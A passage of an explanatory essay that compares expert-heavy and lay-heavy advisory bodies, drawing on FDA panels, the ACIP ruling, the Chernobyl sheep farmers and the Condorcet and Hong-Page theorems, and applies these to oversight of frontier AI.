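# Experts and Laypeople on Advisory Bodies: How the Mix Affects Technology Oversight

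## Advisory bodies and who sits on them

An advisory body is a group that a government or a company formally asks for advice while keeping the final decision for itself. Such bodies handle questions that officials lack the knowledge to settle, or that the public would not trust officials to settle alone. Examples include whether a new drug is safe enough to sell, for how many days scientists may grow a human embryo, and whether a company should release a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). The US executive branch alone has about 1,000 advisory committees, according to *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes*, from the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States, has 50.

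Advisory bodies, unlike regulators, cannot make binding decisions. If the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the company may not sell it, but if an FDA advisory committee votes against one, the FDA considers the vote and makes its own decision. *Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (1992), an Institute of Medicine study requested by the FDA, explains that agency staff usually write the committee's questions. The study takes a committee's independence to mean freedom from the company whose product is under review, from anyone else who stands to gain or lose, and from the FDA itself. Its concerns about independence extend to details such as late papers, the tone of the agenda questions and the seating plan.

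An advisory body's recommendations can come close to being decisions. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, a federal judge's ruling (Murphy, 2026), describes the effects of those recommendations. Insurers must cover a vaccine at no cost to the patient once ACIP has recommended it and the CDC's director has adopted the recommendation, and a federal programme buys children's vaccines from a list that ACIP draws up. Membership of such a committee therefore matters, and people have gone to court over who sits on ACIP.

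### Four kinds of member

Four kinds of people sit on advisory bodies, so the usual division into experts and laypeople is too coarse. A subject expert knows the matter under review, as a cardiologist does on a panel about a heart drug. An expert from another field is trained in something else, such as statistics, law or philosophy. A consumer or patient representative speaks for the people who use a product or have a disease, often as a member of an advocacy group. A citizen chosen by lottery speaks for no organisation.

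An expert member is someone whom the appointing authority chose for specialist knowledge of the matter under review, and a lay member is someone without specialist training in it. An expert from another field can be either, depending on the question. A statistician on a drug panel is an expert member because judging whether the trial data support the company's claims is part of the matter under review. A judge on a commission about embryo research is a lay member. A body is expert-heavy if most of its voting members are experts and lay-heavy if most are lay. People without a vote do not count, so an assembly of laypeople is lay-heavy even if it hears from fifty professors.

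Representatives and randomly selected citizens usually both count as lay members, but they are chosen differently. Representatives are nominated and then appointed. For its consumer seats, for example, the FDA (2025) asked for names and invited consumer organisations to take part in the selection. Representatives usually have a constituency, some history with the issue and a term of several years in which to learn the job. Citizens are chosen by lot. Organisers typically post invitations to thousands of random addresses, then draw from the people who reply so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. These members answer to nobody afterwards, tend to arrive knowing little about the subject, and depend on the organisers for most of what they hear. A company that wanted to influence a patient representative might therefore fund the patient group,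 but with a citizens' panel it would do better to try to influence the choice of speakers.

A seat's title does not always show whether its holder is an expert. In FDA's *Advisory Committee Membership Types*, an academic or practitioner may serve as a patient family representative or a general public representative as well as in a scientific seat. In the 1970s the FDA put non-expert consumer representatives without votes on its drug committees, and they often could not take part in the discussion, according to the 1992 study's chapter on membership (National Academies Press' *Committee Membership*). The agency's drug bureau then switched to consumer group nominees with technical qualifications and gave them votes. The Institute of Medicine approved of the change and wanted every voting member to have scientific or technical competence.

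At an FDA listening session, representatives of consumer groups said that many consumer seats on the agency's advisory committees were vacant or had gone to people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*. If they are right, counting lay members by seat title will overstate their number.

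### From two lay votes to all of them

FDA drug panels are among the more expert-heavy advisory bodies. The FDA gives nine as the usual number of standing members, including the chair, while *Participate In FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, a patient guide from NCATS, a centre of the US National Institutes of Health, gives 10 to 15. The difference matters little in practice because the agency adds temporary members, including patient representatives, to suit each meeting. A typical drug panel has about a dozen voting members, usually including one consumer representative and one patient representative. An industry representative generally sits on the panel too, but cannot vote. Laypeople therefore have at most two of the twelve or so votes, and fewer if the consumer representative is a pharmacist. On medical device panels, a 1976 law gives the consumer representative no vote.

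Other bodies have a legal limit on their share of experts. When the US Congress set up a commission in 1974 to propose rules for research on human subjects, it allowed at most five of the eleven members to be scientists who had done such research. The UK's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, must have a lay majority. It is a licensing body rather than an advisory one, but an advisory body could copy its membership rule.

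At the far end of the range, citizens' assemblies give laypeople every vote. Between 40 and 150 randomly selected residents hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, while experts appear as witnesses. (Smaller versions are called citizens' juries or panels.) Under the standards in *Generative learning*, from Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, organisers should tell witnesses to support the members' discussion without leading it. Members decide their own questions and, ideally, choose some of the witnesses. Specialists still have a good deal of influence behind the scenes, through an advisory group that checks the materials for accuracy and balance, and sometimes through an "expert lead" who helps to pick the speakers.

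### What "fairly balanced" requires

The general US law on advisory committees, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, requires charters, open meetings and "balanced membership", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The statute itself requires membership to be "fairly balanced", both in the viewpoints that members bring and in relation to the committee's work. It also prohibits the appointing authority and special interests from inappropriately influencing the committee's advice.

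The Act sets no ratio of experts to laypeople and does not list which points of view must be represented. It also leaves the method of appointment open, according to the Congressional Research Service's brief *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The balance rules clearly cover committees that Congress creates, but they apply to executive branch committees only "to the extent they are applicable", and the National Academies observe that the Act never defines that extent.

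The Institute of Medicine and GSA have each read the statute's balance requirement to suit their own work, and its wording allows both readings. In 1992 the Institute complained that the requirement gave agency heads little practical help. Balance is easy to picture on a committee about labour relations, where unions and employers both get seats, but a panel on kidney drugs has no obvious sides. The Institute recommended a mix of scientific disciplines and scientific opinions. It considered and rejected seats for particular constituencies regardless of their members' scientific competence, because patients and consumers could testify instead. GSA favoured broader experience in 2024, when its administrator, Robin Carnahan, said new regulations would help agencies draw on people with "lived experiences" and on affected communities.

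In *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a 2012 law review article, Walters found that judges had generally either declined to apply the fair balance requirement or deferred heavily to the agency, on the grounds that the Act gave them no standard to apply.

Judge Murphy's ruling on ACIP in March 2026 is an exception. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had dismissed all 17 members in June 2025 and announced the first replacements two days later, although selection usually took about two years. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. By the time of the ruling ACIP had 15 members, and Murphy found meaningful vaccine experience in only six, "even under the most generous reading". The others included a psychiatrist, an emergency physician and a professor of operations management. The government argued that all the members had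 advanced degrees and expertise from a wide range of fields. Murphy did not doubt their expertise in those fields, but ACIP's work is vaccines, and he held that the medical groups would probably win their claim that the committee was not fairly balanced. By Murphy's count, the committee had a lay majority on vaccines, even though every member had an advanced degree.

The ruling requires a technical committee to have some minimum share of experts, though it gives no number. It is less clear how widely this requirement applies. Murphy relied a good deal on ACIP's own charter, which requires members to know about vaccines or immunisation, so a committee with the same members but a looser charter might be acceptable. He also relied on ACIP's "membership balance plan", in which an agency explains how it will achieve balance. GSA's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration’s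 Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) ended the duty to write such a plan that December, so future judges may have less to hold an agency to.

The ruling could still be overturned. The government has appealed against the part that blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees, and at the hearing in October 2026 the chief judge of the appeals court complained that Murphy had not explained why blocking them was legally justified (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). By then ACIP had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings.

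### Three tests and four positions

"Balanced" describes who sits on an advisory body. Whether the mix does any good depends on what the body produces, and three tests cover most of what people want from it.

The first test is whether the body notices a danger that others missed, early enough for someone to act. Measuring this requires a later outcome to check against. If some members of an FDA panel voted for a drug that the agency later withdrew as unsafe, those votes were misses, and researchers can check which kinds of member cast them. The score has to include false alarms too, because a panel that always voted no would catch every dangerous drug but block all the good ones. It also helps to compare the panel with a second body, or with the agency's own reviewers, looking at the same evidence at the same time, because a correct warning may otherwise only show that the danger was easy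 to see.

Resistance to capture, the bending of a body's advice towards the interests of those it is meant to check, is harder to observe. A conflict of interest, meaning a financial or organisational tie that could bias a member's judgement, is only a reason to suspect capture. The FDA compares members' interests with each meeting's agenda and excludes anyone with a conflict unless it grants a waiver, which the law allows when the interest is small or remote, or when the agency needs that person badly enough. Researchers can look for capture by comparing how members with and without ties vote on the same question. This comparison does not detect pressure from the appointing authority, but they can look for that by checking whether the advice changes when the authority replaces the members, and how often a body gives its commissioner unwelcome advice.

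The last test is whether the guidance is usable. Uptake, the share of a body's recommendations that the commissioning authority carries out, is easy to count but can mislead. It can be high because the body recommended what officials had already planned, or low because ministers were afraid to follow good advice. A fairer measurement also assesses whether the advice answered the question and whether an official could act on it without guessing what the members meant. An official could act on "Warn of liver damage on the label", but "Developers should behave responsibly" is too vague, even though any government could easily accept it.

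People disagree about the right mix of experts and laypeople, and most hold one of four positions. Some want expert majorities, because the dangers of a technical product often lie in details that only specialists understand. Others want lay majorities, because the people who bear a risk should decide whether to accept it and because outsiders have no obligations to the field. A third group would have experts estimate what is likely to happen and laypeople judge what would be acceptable. The fourth group thinks the ratio of seats matters less than who appoints the members and whether whoever commissions their advice can ignore it.

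## The case for expert majorities

Supporters of expert majorities argue that some hazards show up only in data, and only people who can read the data will notice them. Everyone else, they say, judges a danger much more by how easily they can picture it than by how likely it is. Advice that gets the technology wrong is useless to officials and harmful if they follow it. Supporters conclude that people who understand the matter under review should hold most of the votes on an advisory body.

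Two American lawyers, Stephen Breyer and Cass Sunstein, supplied much of this argument. Both were writing about regulators, but applying their view to committee membership is a modest extension, since a committee that misjudges a risk passes the mistake on to the regulator it advises.

### Fear of the wrong things

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, first published a year before he joined the US Supreme Court in 1994, Breyer (1995) blamed a loop for why some safety rules cost so much and achieved so little. The public misjudges a risk, Congress overreacts, regulators working from uncertain science look as if they are guessing, and the public grows more alarmed. Zubler (1994), in a review of the book, repeated some of its examples. At a waste dump in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3 million of cleaning raised the number of days a year that children could eat the soil without harm from 70 to 245,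 though the site was a swamp and no children were eating the soil. A sewage rule meant to save one life every five years would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year, because it encouraged towns to burn the waste.

Breyer's remedy was a small, prestigious group of career officials with experience in several agencies, whom politicians could not easily pressure. He wanted officials with broad experience because he thought specialists were also to blame. He argued that regulators suffer from "tunnel vision" and try to eliminate the last traces of the risk they oversee, regardless of the consequences elsewhere.

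In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) put more weight on psychology. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared its experts' views of health risks with the public's. The public's top five included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites, but the experts rated none of these a high concern. The public put indoor radon, an invisible radioactive gas, near the bottom, while the experts rated it high. EPA spending seemed to follow the public's list.

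That comparison treats the experts' ranking as the standard, so it cannot show that the experts were right. The psychologist Paul Slovic, whose studies Sunstein was reviewing, provides better evidence because his participants' estimates can be checked against death counts. Slovic told people that about 50,000 Americans a year died in motor vehicle accidents and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. They overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, which make the news, and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. Sunstein also cites a finding that people would pay more for flight insurance covering terrorism than for insurance covering every cause. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) argues that strong emotion makes people neglect probability and so overestimate the benefits of precautions.

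Slovic himself thought instead that ordinary people had a richer idea of risk than experts, because they also considered whether a danger was dreaded, involuntary or unfairly shared. Sunstein replied that the researchers had supplied those factors and asked people to score hazards on them, which does not show that the factors caused the fear. The factors also did not fit the rankings very well. People ranked smoking ninth among ninety hazards and marijuana 85th, though smoking does not seem less voluntary. A simpler explanation is that they thought smoking killed many more people.

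Sunstein has the stronger argument in that exchange, but the surveys questioned people who had not been given evidence, while lay members of an advisory body hear evidence first. One of his own examples suggests that this helps. Parents in New York demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, against expert advice that the risk was small, and changed their minds once they found that the schools would close for weeks. But he also reports that people's concern about a tiny risk rises when they discuss it, even if most of what they hear is trustworthy reassurance. More discussion may therefore not be enough unless someone also presents the costs and probabilities to the members.

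### Whose knowledge counts

The British sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans worked in a field that had spent decades arguing for more public involvement in technical decisions. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they accepted much of that work, including its finding that scientists' judgement is partly social, but complained that it gave no reason to limit public involvement. They proposed basing the right to a technical say on experience of the subject, and treating the political say that every citizen has as a separate matter.

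Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two useful levels of knowledge. Someone with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. Someone with interactional expertise can hold a serious conversation with the people who do it, as a good sociologist of physics can with physicists. AIDS activists in San Francisco gained a say in treatment research only after they had learned its language.

Collins and Evans give two crashes in 1984 as examples of too much public judgement. Britain's electricity board ran a train at high speed into a flask for spent nuclear fuel, on television, to show that the flasks were safe, and the flask survived. Other specialists objected that the organisers had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact, when wheels or rails could have made the damage worse. Later that year two US agencies crashed an airliner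 carrying a new fuel meant to reduce fires, and it burned so spectacularly that newspapers declared the fuel a failure. Specialists pointed out that the crash had been harder than planned, that some passengers could have escaped, and that unburned fuel had helped to cool the flames. The pictures made the flask test look more conclusive than it was and the fuel look less effective than it was. Collins and Evans add that the public seemed to doubt the electricity board's chairman anyway, which they attribute to an ordinary ability to judge whether a speaker is trustworthy.

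Collins and Evans also count some people without formal qualifications as experts. After the Chernobyl accident contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in north-west England, government scientists took little notice of local sheep farmers, who knew how their animals behaved and how rainwater moved on the fells. Other sociologists had made the farmers a famous case of "lay expertise". Collins and Evans call that term a contradiction, because the farmers were experts without certificates, and they say the scientists should have learned from them. On this view, a farmer whom a ministry appointed for that knowledge would be an expert member.

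By the same reasoning, a scientist who does not specialize in the subject has no more technical standing than any other citizen. Judge Murphy took a similar view on ACIP when he declined to count advanced degrees in other subjects as vaccine experience.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

Even if each expert judges a risk better than each layperson, the effect of the mix on a whole committee's judgment is not obvious. The standard tool for working it out is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose that every voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that the votes are independent, meaning that knowing whether one voter is right doesn't change the odds that another is. Then, as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), the majority's chance of being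 right rises, approaching 100%.

A majority can be right more often than any of its members. Suppose three voters judge independently and are each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right in 44.1% (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such voters, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

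| Voters | Each voter right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 70% | 92% |
| 11 | 55% | 63% |
| 101 | 55% | 84% |
| 11 | 45% | 37% |
| 101 | 45% | 16% |

The last two rows worry Breyer's side. When voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right, and people who judge by vividness could well fall below 50% on a question like radon. Above 50%, adding voters can make up for a lack of skill, but slowly. It takes about 200 voters at 55% to match eleven at 70%, and few advisory bodies have 200 members.

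The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the trade-off in adding weaker members to a group: they lower its average competence, but a larger group more easily outvotes individual errors. With the same illustrative figures, nine experts who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 90% of the time. Adding two lay members at 55% lowers that only slightly, to 89%, and adding two members who were each right more than about 60% of the time would raise it. A lay majority lowers accuracy more. Six members at 55% and five at 70% reach a correct majority about 79% of the time, against 92% for eleven experts. If the figures are anywhere near realistic, they support an expert majority on factual questions but give little reason to exclude lay members altogether.

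### When experts share their mistakes

Independence is the theorem's assumption least likely to hold. A secret ballot does not guarantee it, because people who never speak to each other can still err for the same reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among the causes of such common errors, and specialists who trained in the same few departments share all three.

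Shared errors can make an expert majority much less accurate. Suppose that in four cases out of five the experts' training helps them and each is right 80% of the time, while in the fifth it misleads them all and each is right only 30% of the time. Each expert is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of an eleven-member panel is right only about 81% of the time, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. A panel of a thousand would do no better, because most of its members would still be wrong in the fifth case. A majority of 101 independent laypeople, each right 55% of the time, would be more accurate than either panel.

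Supporters of expert majorities can answer that laypeople don't form their views independently either. They see the same news, and members of a citizens' assembly hear the same witnesses. Sunstein describes how fears spread as each person treats the worry of those before them as evidence, and how groups of like-minded people become more extreme after talking. He concedes that experts are susceptible to both effects. He also reports "affiliation bias" among toxicologists, with those in industry much less worried about chemicals than those in government or universities. But the gap between toxicologists of every kind and the public was far larger.

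That answer puts the two groups on an equal footing but doesn't restore the 92%. A better remedy is to choose experts who would make different mistakes, by mixing specialisms, employers and schools of thought, and by including experts without formal qualifications. Lay members may offer some of the same benefit, which is one reason others want more of them.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

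The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. There is one to whether a drug will cause liver failure in one patient in 10,000, but there may not be one to whether patients should accept that risk to reduce their pain. Even if there is, toxicologists have no special knowledge of it. Zubler made this point against Breyer, who had written that the reader of a drug label wants to know what to do. People take medicines for different reasons and differ in how much risk they will tolerate, so one instruction cannot suit them all.

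Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to separate competence from authority. They suppose that London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained the owners' right to a say, but the farmers would still have been the ones who knew about sheep.

Sunstein accepts part of the objection. He thinks experts who look only at the number of lives at stake are "genuinely obtuse", and that governments may reasonably spend more on dangers that are hard to avoid or mainly affect children. He concludes that policy should respond to people's values but not to their errors.

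Slovic and the law professor Dan Kahan doubt that anyone can separate the two so neatly. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue in *Fear of Democracy* that risk rules also endorse one cultural outlook over another, and that cost-benefit analysis hides this. They grant that hiding it might even be the best defence of cost-benefit analysis, since it keeps a divisive fight out of the law. Sunstein (2006) answered in *Misfearing* that culture mostly works through the same mental shortcuts and social pressures that produce error. Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews shape expert assessments as well. If so, an expert majority brings its own values to an advisory body along with its data, probably without noticing.

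Breyer, whom Senator Joseph Biden called "presumptuous and elitist" at his confirmation hearings, argued that a single expert group publishing its criteria would make it easier for Congress and the public to see what the executive was doing. Expert influence is easier to defend on an advisory body, because an accountable official still makes the decision. This defence works well when the experts report an estimate. It is weaker when they vote on whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks, because that vote mixes the estimate with a value judgement and the official cannot easily separate the two. One response is to keep the expert majority and ask it narrower questions, and another is to put the value questions to laypeople.

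### Advice on frontier AI

These works all predate frontier AI, but their premises carry over fairly directly. A body advising on whether to release a model would have to judge whether the developer's safety tests were hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability, and whether a good result reflects how the model will behave in use. People who have never built or run such tests will struggle with both questions. A polished demonstration of a safe model would have the same weakness as the fuel flask on television, and one alarming transcript could mislead as the burning airliner did. On this view, most of the votes should go to people who have trained, tested or attacked such models.

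Collins and Evans would define that group by relevant experience. It would include a self-taught hacker who regularly gets past the safeguards of large models, but not a famous computer scientist who has never worked on such models. A nurse might also qualify on the narrower question of how a medical chatbot fails on a ward.

The difficulties also apply to frontier AI. Its specialists come from a few companies and laboratories, so they may well share financial interests and make similar errors. No one knows whether they are right 70% of the time about dangers that have not yet occurred, though forecasting records give a partial check. Vividness could distort lay judgement, since people may overrate a catastrophe they have seen in films and ignore one they have not.

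Collins and Evans also make the expert share depend on how settled the science is. When specialists have reached agreement, officials can simply consult them. When they have not, the public's share grows, and it grows further if the outcome depends on what people choose to do, as with global warming. How AI will change work or politics over twenty years seems to depend on people's choices in this way. Whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen is much closer to a question specialists can settle, and the case for an expert majority is strongest there.

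## The case for lay majorities

Supporters of lay majorities usually agree that specialists estimate dangers better than other people do, but they think an estimate does not settle how much danger is worth accepting. They add that specialists overlook what everyone in their field takes for granted, and that a company can win over a small expert committee more easily than a group of citizens drawn by lot. These arguments are independent, and some support far more lay votes than others do.

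### Who decides which risks are acceptable

In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, the British sociologist Brian Wynne (2008) argued that officials often settle the most important question before any expert starts work. When they call nuclear power or genetically modified crops a "risk issue", they assume that safety is all the public cares about. Someone who objects to the crops because of who will own and control them then seems to have misunderstood the safety data. Wynne thinks every citizen is qualified to help decide what the issue is, but he complained that critics kept wrongly accusing him of believing that every citizen can also estimate the chance of a reactor explosion.

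Collins and Evans wanted to leave these wider concerns to political institutions. Wynne replied that in practice officials decide the technical and political parts together and then present the result as science. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, had reached a similar conclusion in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her book on scientific advisers to US regulators. She thought advisers could not confine themselves to purely scientific questions.

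If so, laypeople have a good claim to many of the votes on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, since the answer depends partly on values. This argument does not justify letting them estimate the risks, or show that a dozen laypeople would represent the public's values better than an elected official. Lay votes may also come too late to address Wynne's complaint, since a lay majority on an FDA committee would still be answering questions the agency chose.

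### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Wynne's best-known evidence comes from his interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, reported in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). Thunderstorms in early May 1986 washed radioactive caesium on to the hills, and scientists and ministers dismissed the effects as negligible. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that on 13 May the agriculture ministry found lamb containing 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. Lambs excrete half of their caesium about every 12 days, so three weeks would have reduced 1,500 becquerels to about 450 if the lambs ate no more of it.

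The sheep kept eating caesium with the new grass. The scientists had relied on studies of lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up, but the fells are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile. In July the government made the ban indefinite. The restrictions at first covered roughly 9,000 British farms and more than four million sheep, and the last controls did not end until June 2012.

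The farmers' knowledge was about sheep and grass, and Wynne does not report that any of them spotted the mistake about soil. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley pastures until caesium levels fell, but hill farms have very little valley grass, and a full flock would have stripped it within days and damaged the next year's breeding. Some farmers who waited as advised lost their compensation because they had not sold in time. Scientists then tested whether spreading the ground with bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, would help, and fenced sheep into plots to compare the results. The farmers warned that sheep used to open fell would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later abandoned the experiment because the fenced sheep had lost condition.

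Some farmers also doubted the measurements because they had watched people make them. One saw a monitor retest 13 or 14 sheep that had failed, and only three failed again. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site with a long record of secrecy and a serious reactor fire in 1957. Government scientists insisted that the mix of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from there and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were partly right, though their suspicion was based more on the authorities' record than on physical evidence.

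### Local experience or lay judgement

An accountant from London would not have known about the valley grass or the fences. Collins and Evans are right to count the farmers as experts, because the farmers' most useful knowledge came from years of work with hill sheep. A wider choice of scientists might also have prevented the mistake about soil. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had warned the government that caesium would persist on the fells, but that the physics-minded advisory system had ignored them.

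Several farmers refused to believe the scientists about Sellafield because the same scientists had just been wrong, with equal confidence, about whether there would be any effects and how long the ban would last. Any attentive outsider could have made that objection without knowing anything about sheep, but people inside the system apparently did not.

Ending the restrictions also involved judging whether a small radiation dose justified the cost and disruption to hill farms, which measurements could not settle. The Food Standards Agency tested sheep from the restricted areas in 2010 and 2011, and its experts, prompted by new international guidance, estimated that the most exposed consumers would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts a year from the meat, against the usual reference level of 1. The agency consulted farmers, their unions and the meat industry before it lifted the controls. Earlier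 consultation had not led to looser controls. In 1997 farmers and other groups considered alternatives to monitoring, such as clean feed or a drug to reduce the caesium that sheep absorbed, and rejected most of them, partly to protect the reputation of upland lamb.

For AI, the equivalent of the farmers would be people with long experience of a setting where a system is used, such as teachers, claims clerks or the maintainers of software that AI agents now edit. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) tried something similar with residents of Montréal. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped build a set of 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces, which Mushkani used to adjust an image generator. When residents compared the adjusted model with the original, they preferred the adjusted one in 700 cases and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. Local knowledge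 evidently improved the system a little, though the residents were judging what makes a good street rather than looking for dangers. A lottery would select people with the relevant experience only by luck, so an advisory body that wants them should recruit them directly.

### The Hong and Page theorem

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, makes a broader claim that does not depend on local experience. She argues that a large group of ordinary people can solve problems better than a few very able ones because its members think in more varied ways. Nobody can predict which problems a country will face, so nobody can know whose way of thinking will help, and the simplest way to get variety is to include everyone. Where that is impractical, she favours representatives chosen at random.

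Landemore relies on a mathematical result from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) notes that people have typically taken this result to favour democracy over government by experts. Hong and Page began with a simulation in which they placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a short computer procedure defined by three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its three checks found one. In a group, each solver started where the last had stopped. The numbers could be as high as 20, which allowed 6,840 possible solvers. Over 50 trials, groups of ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average value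 of 96.1, while groups of the ten best individual solvers reached 93.5.

The members of the random group, however, were nearly as able as the best solvers. In one run that Hong and Page describe, with steps of up to 12 places, the best of all the solvers scored 87.3 working alone and the worst scored 84.3. Laypeople rarely come that close to toxicologists on a question about toxicology.

The theorem that Hong and Page offered to explain the simulation has four main assumptions:

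- No solver ever replaces a solution with a worse one.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever the group might get stuck short of the best solution, at least one available solver can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page then draw solvers at random from this set, allowing repeats. They prove that, with probability one, there are two group sizes, N₁ and a larger N, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the best N₁ from a random group of N. A large enough random group includes the solvers needed to get past each sticking point, so it always finds the best solution. When N is much larger than N₁, the best N₁ are all copies of the single best solver, so together they do no better than that solver alone.

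*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four possible solutions, scored 25, 50, 75 and 100. Solver A can turn a 25 into a 50 and a 75 into a 100, but gets stuck at 50. Solver B can only turn a 50 into a 75. Starting from 25, A reaches 50, B takes it to 75, and A finishes at 100. Averaged over the four starting points, A alone scores 75 and B alone about 69, but together they always reach 100. Solver C can only turn a 25 into a 50. C has the same average as B but adds nothing to A, who can already make that improvement. A newcomer who differs from the others therefore helps only by making progress where they are stuck.

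### Thompson's objections and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found an error in the theorem. If two solutions are equally good, solvers can move the group back and forth between them without improving anything, and the conclusion can fail. Assuming that no two solutions are equally good fixes the error.

Thompson's more serious complaint is that the repaired theorem is trivial. Suppose there are six solvers, and rolling a die picks one of them. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick all six. Ten thousand rolls will pick the best solver far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of it. The theorem then compares the whole pool with its best member, having assumed that the pool always succeeds and that the best member sometimes fails. People also don't behave like copies of a procedure. Ten human painters would divide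 the work of painting a house, whereas ten copies would all paint the same wall. Page had suggested applying the result to hiring, and Thompson answered that it did not apply to hiring.

Thompson also reran the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she attributed the original result to randomness, which computer scientists already knew could improve algorithms.

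Page answered that Thompson's counterexample broke one of his conditions, which is that some solver can always improve on any solution short of the best. Romaniega points out that Page's book stated a weaker condition. Page's reply addresses the error but not the charge of triviality. Hong and Page partly answered that charge in their original paper, where they explained that the best solvers are identical copies in their simplified version but merely similar in a fuller one. In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Singer replied to the point about randomness, arguing that diversity did explain the simulation's results but needed a better measure.

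Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. The original simulation used an unusual kind of problem, in which a point's value is unrelated to its neighbours' values. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, varied this randomness, found that the result was sensitive to it, and advised against reading the result broadly. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports a replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. Romaniega allowed group members to disagree and reach deadlock, changed some other assumptions, and proved the opposite theorem, that ability beats diversity. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson takes a moderate view, arguing that a coach should pick the fastest runners for a relay team, but that Hong and Page's model shows that the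 best individuals do not by definition make the best group.

The theorem is therefore poor support for a lay majority. Its first assumption alone rules out what critics of lay majorities fear most, a member who persuades the others to adopt a worse answer. Landemore replies that discussion filters out bad reasoning, so one more uninformed member does little harm. That may be true, but only evidence of how people behave in meetings can support it.

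### Drawing members by lot

Someone who wants friendly advice from an appointed committee can suggest sympathetic nominees, offer members consulting work, or hint at a job when their terms end. Choosing members by lottery makes nominations pointless and the other methods difficult, because nobody knows who the members will be until shortly before they meet, and most have no career in the field to protect. If 5% of the people in the draw had a financial interest in a technology, an assembly of 100 would include about five of them, and the chance of fifteen or more would be about one in 7,000. By contrast, an official appointing a dozen members could choose only people with such an interest.

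People with a stake in the subject may be overrepresented on a panel chosen by lottery, because they may be keener to accept an invitation, but organisers can ask about ties and exclude people who have them. The larger weakness is that a lottery protects only the choice of members, not the question, the briefing papers or the speakers.

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, proposed a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. They valued random selection because it brings in a range of experience and makes people more likely to accept the results, but they did not argue that it prevents capture. They wanted "leaders in A.I." to help design and organise the process, along with specialists in public participation and former assembly members. An AI company could then influence the agenda without choosing any participants. Meta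 itself ran one of their precedents, a set of forums in which 6,000 randomly selected users discussed rules on bullying in its virtual worlds.

An agency could stop officials from picking favourites without using laypeople, by drawing names at random from a list of qualified specialists. This would help much less if most people on the list had worked for the companies under review or taken their money, as may well be the case with frontier AI. The lottery argument would then favour lay members, since the general population is the only large pool of people without such ties.

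### One lay seat or a majority

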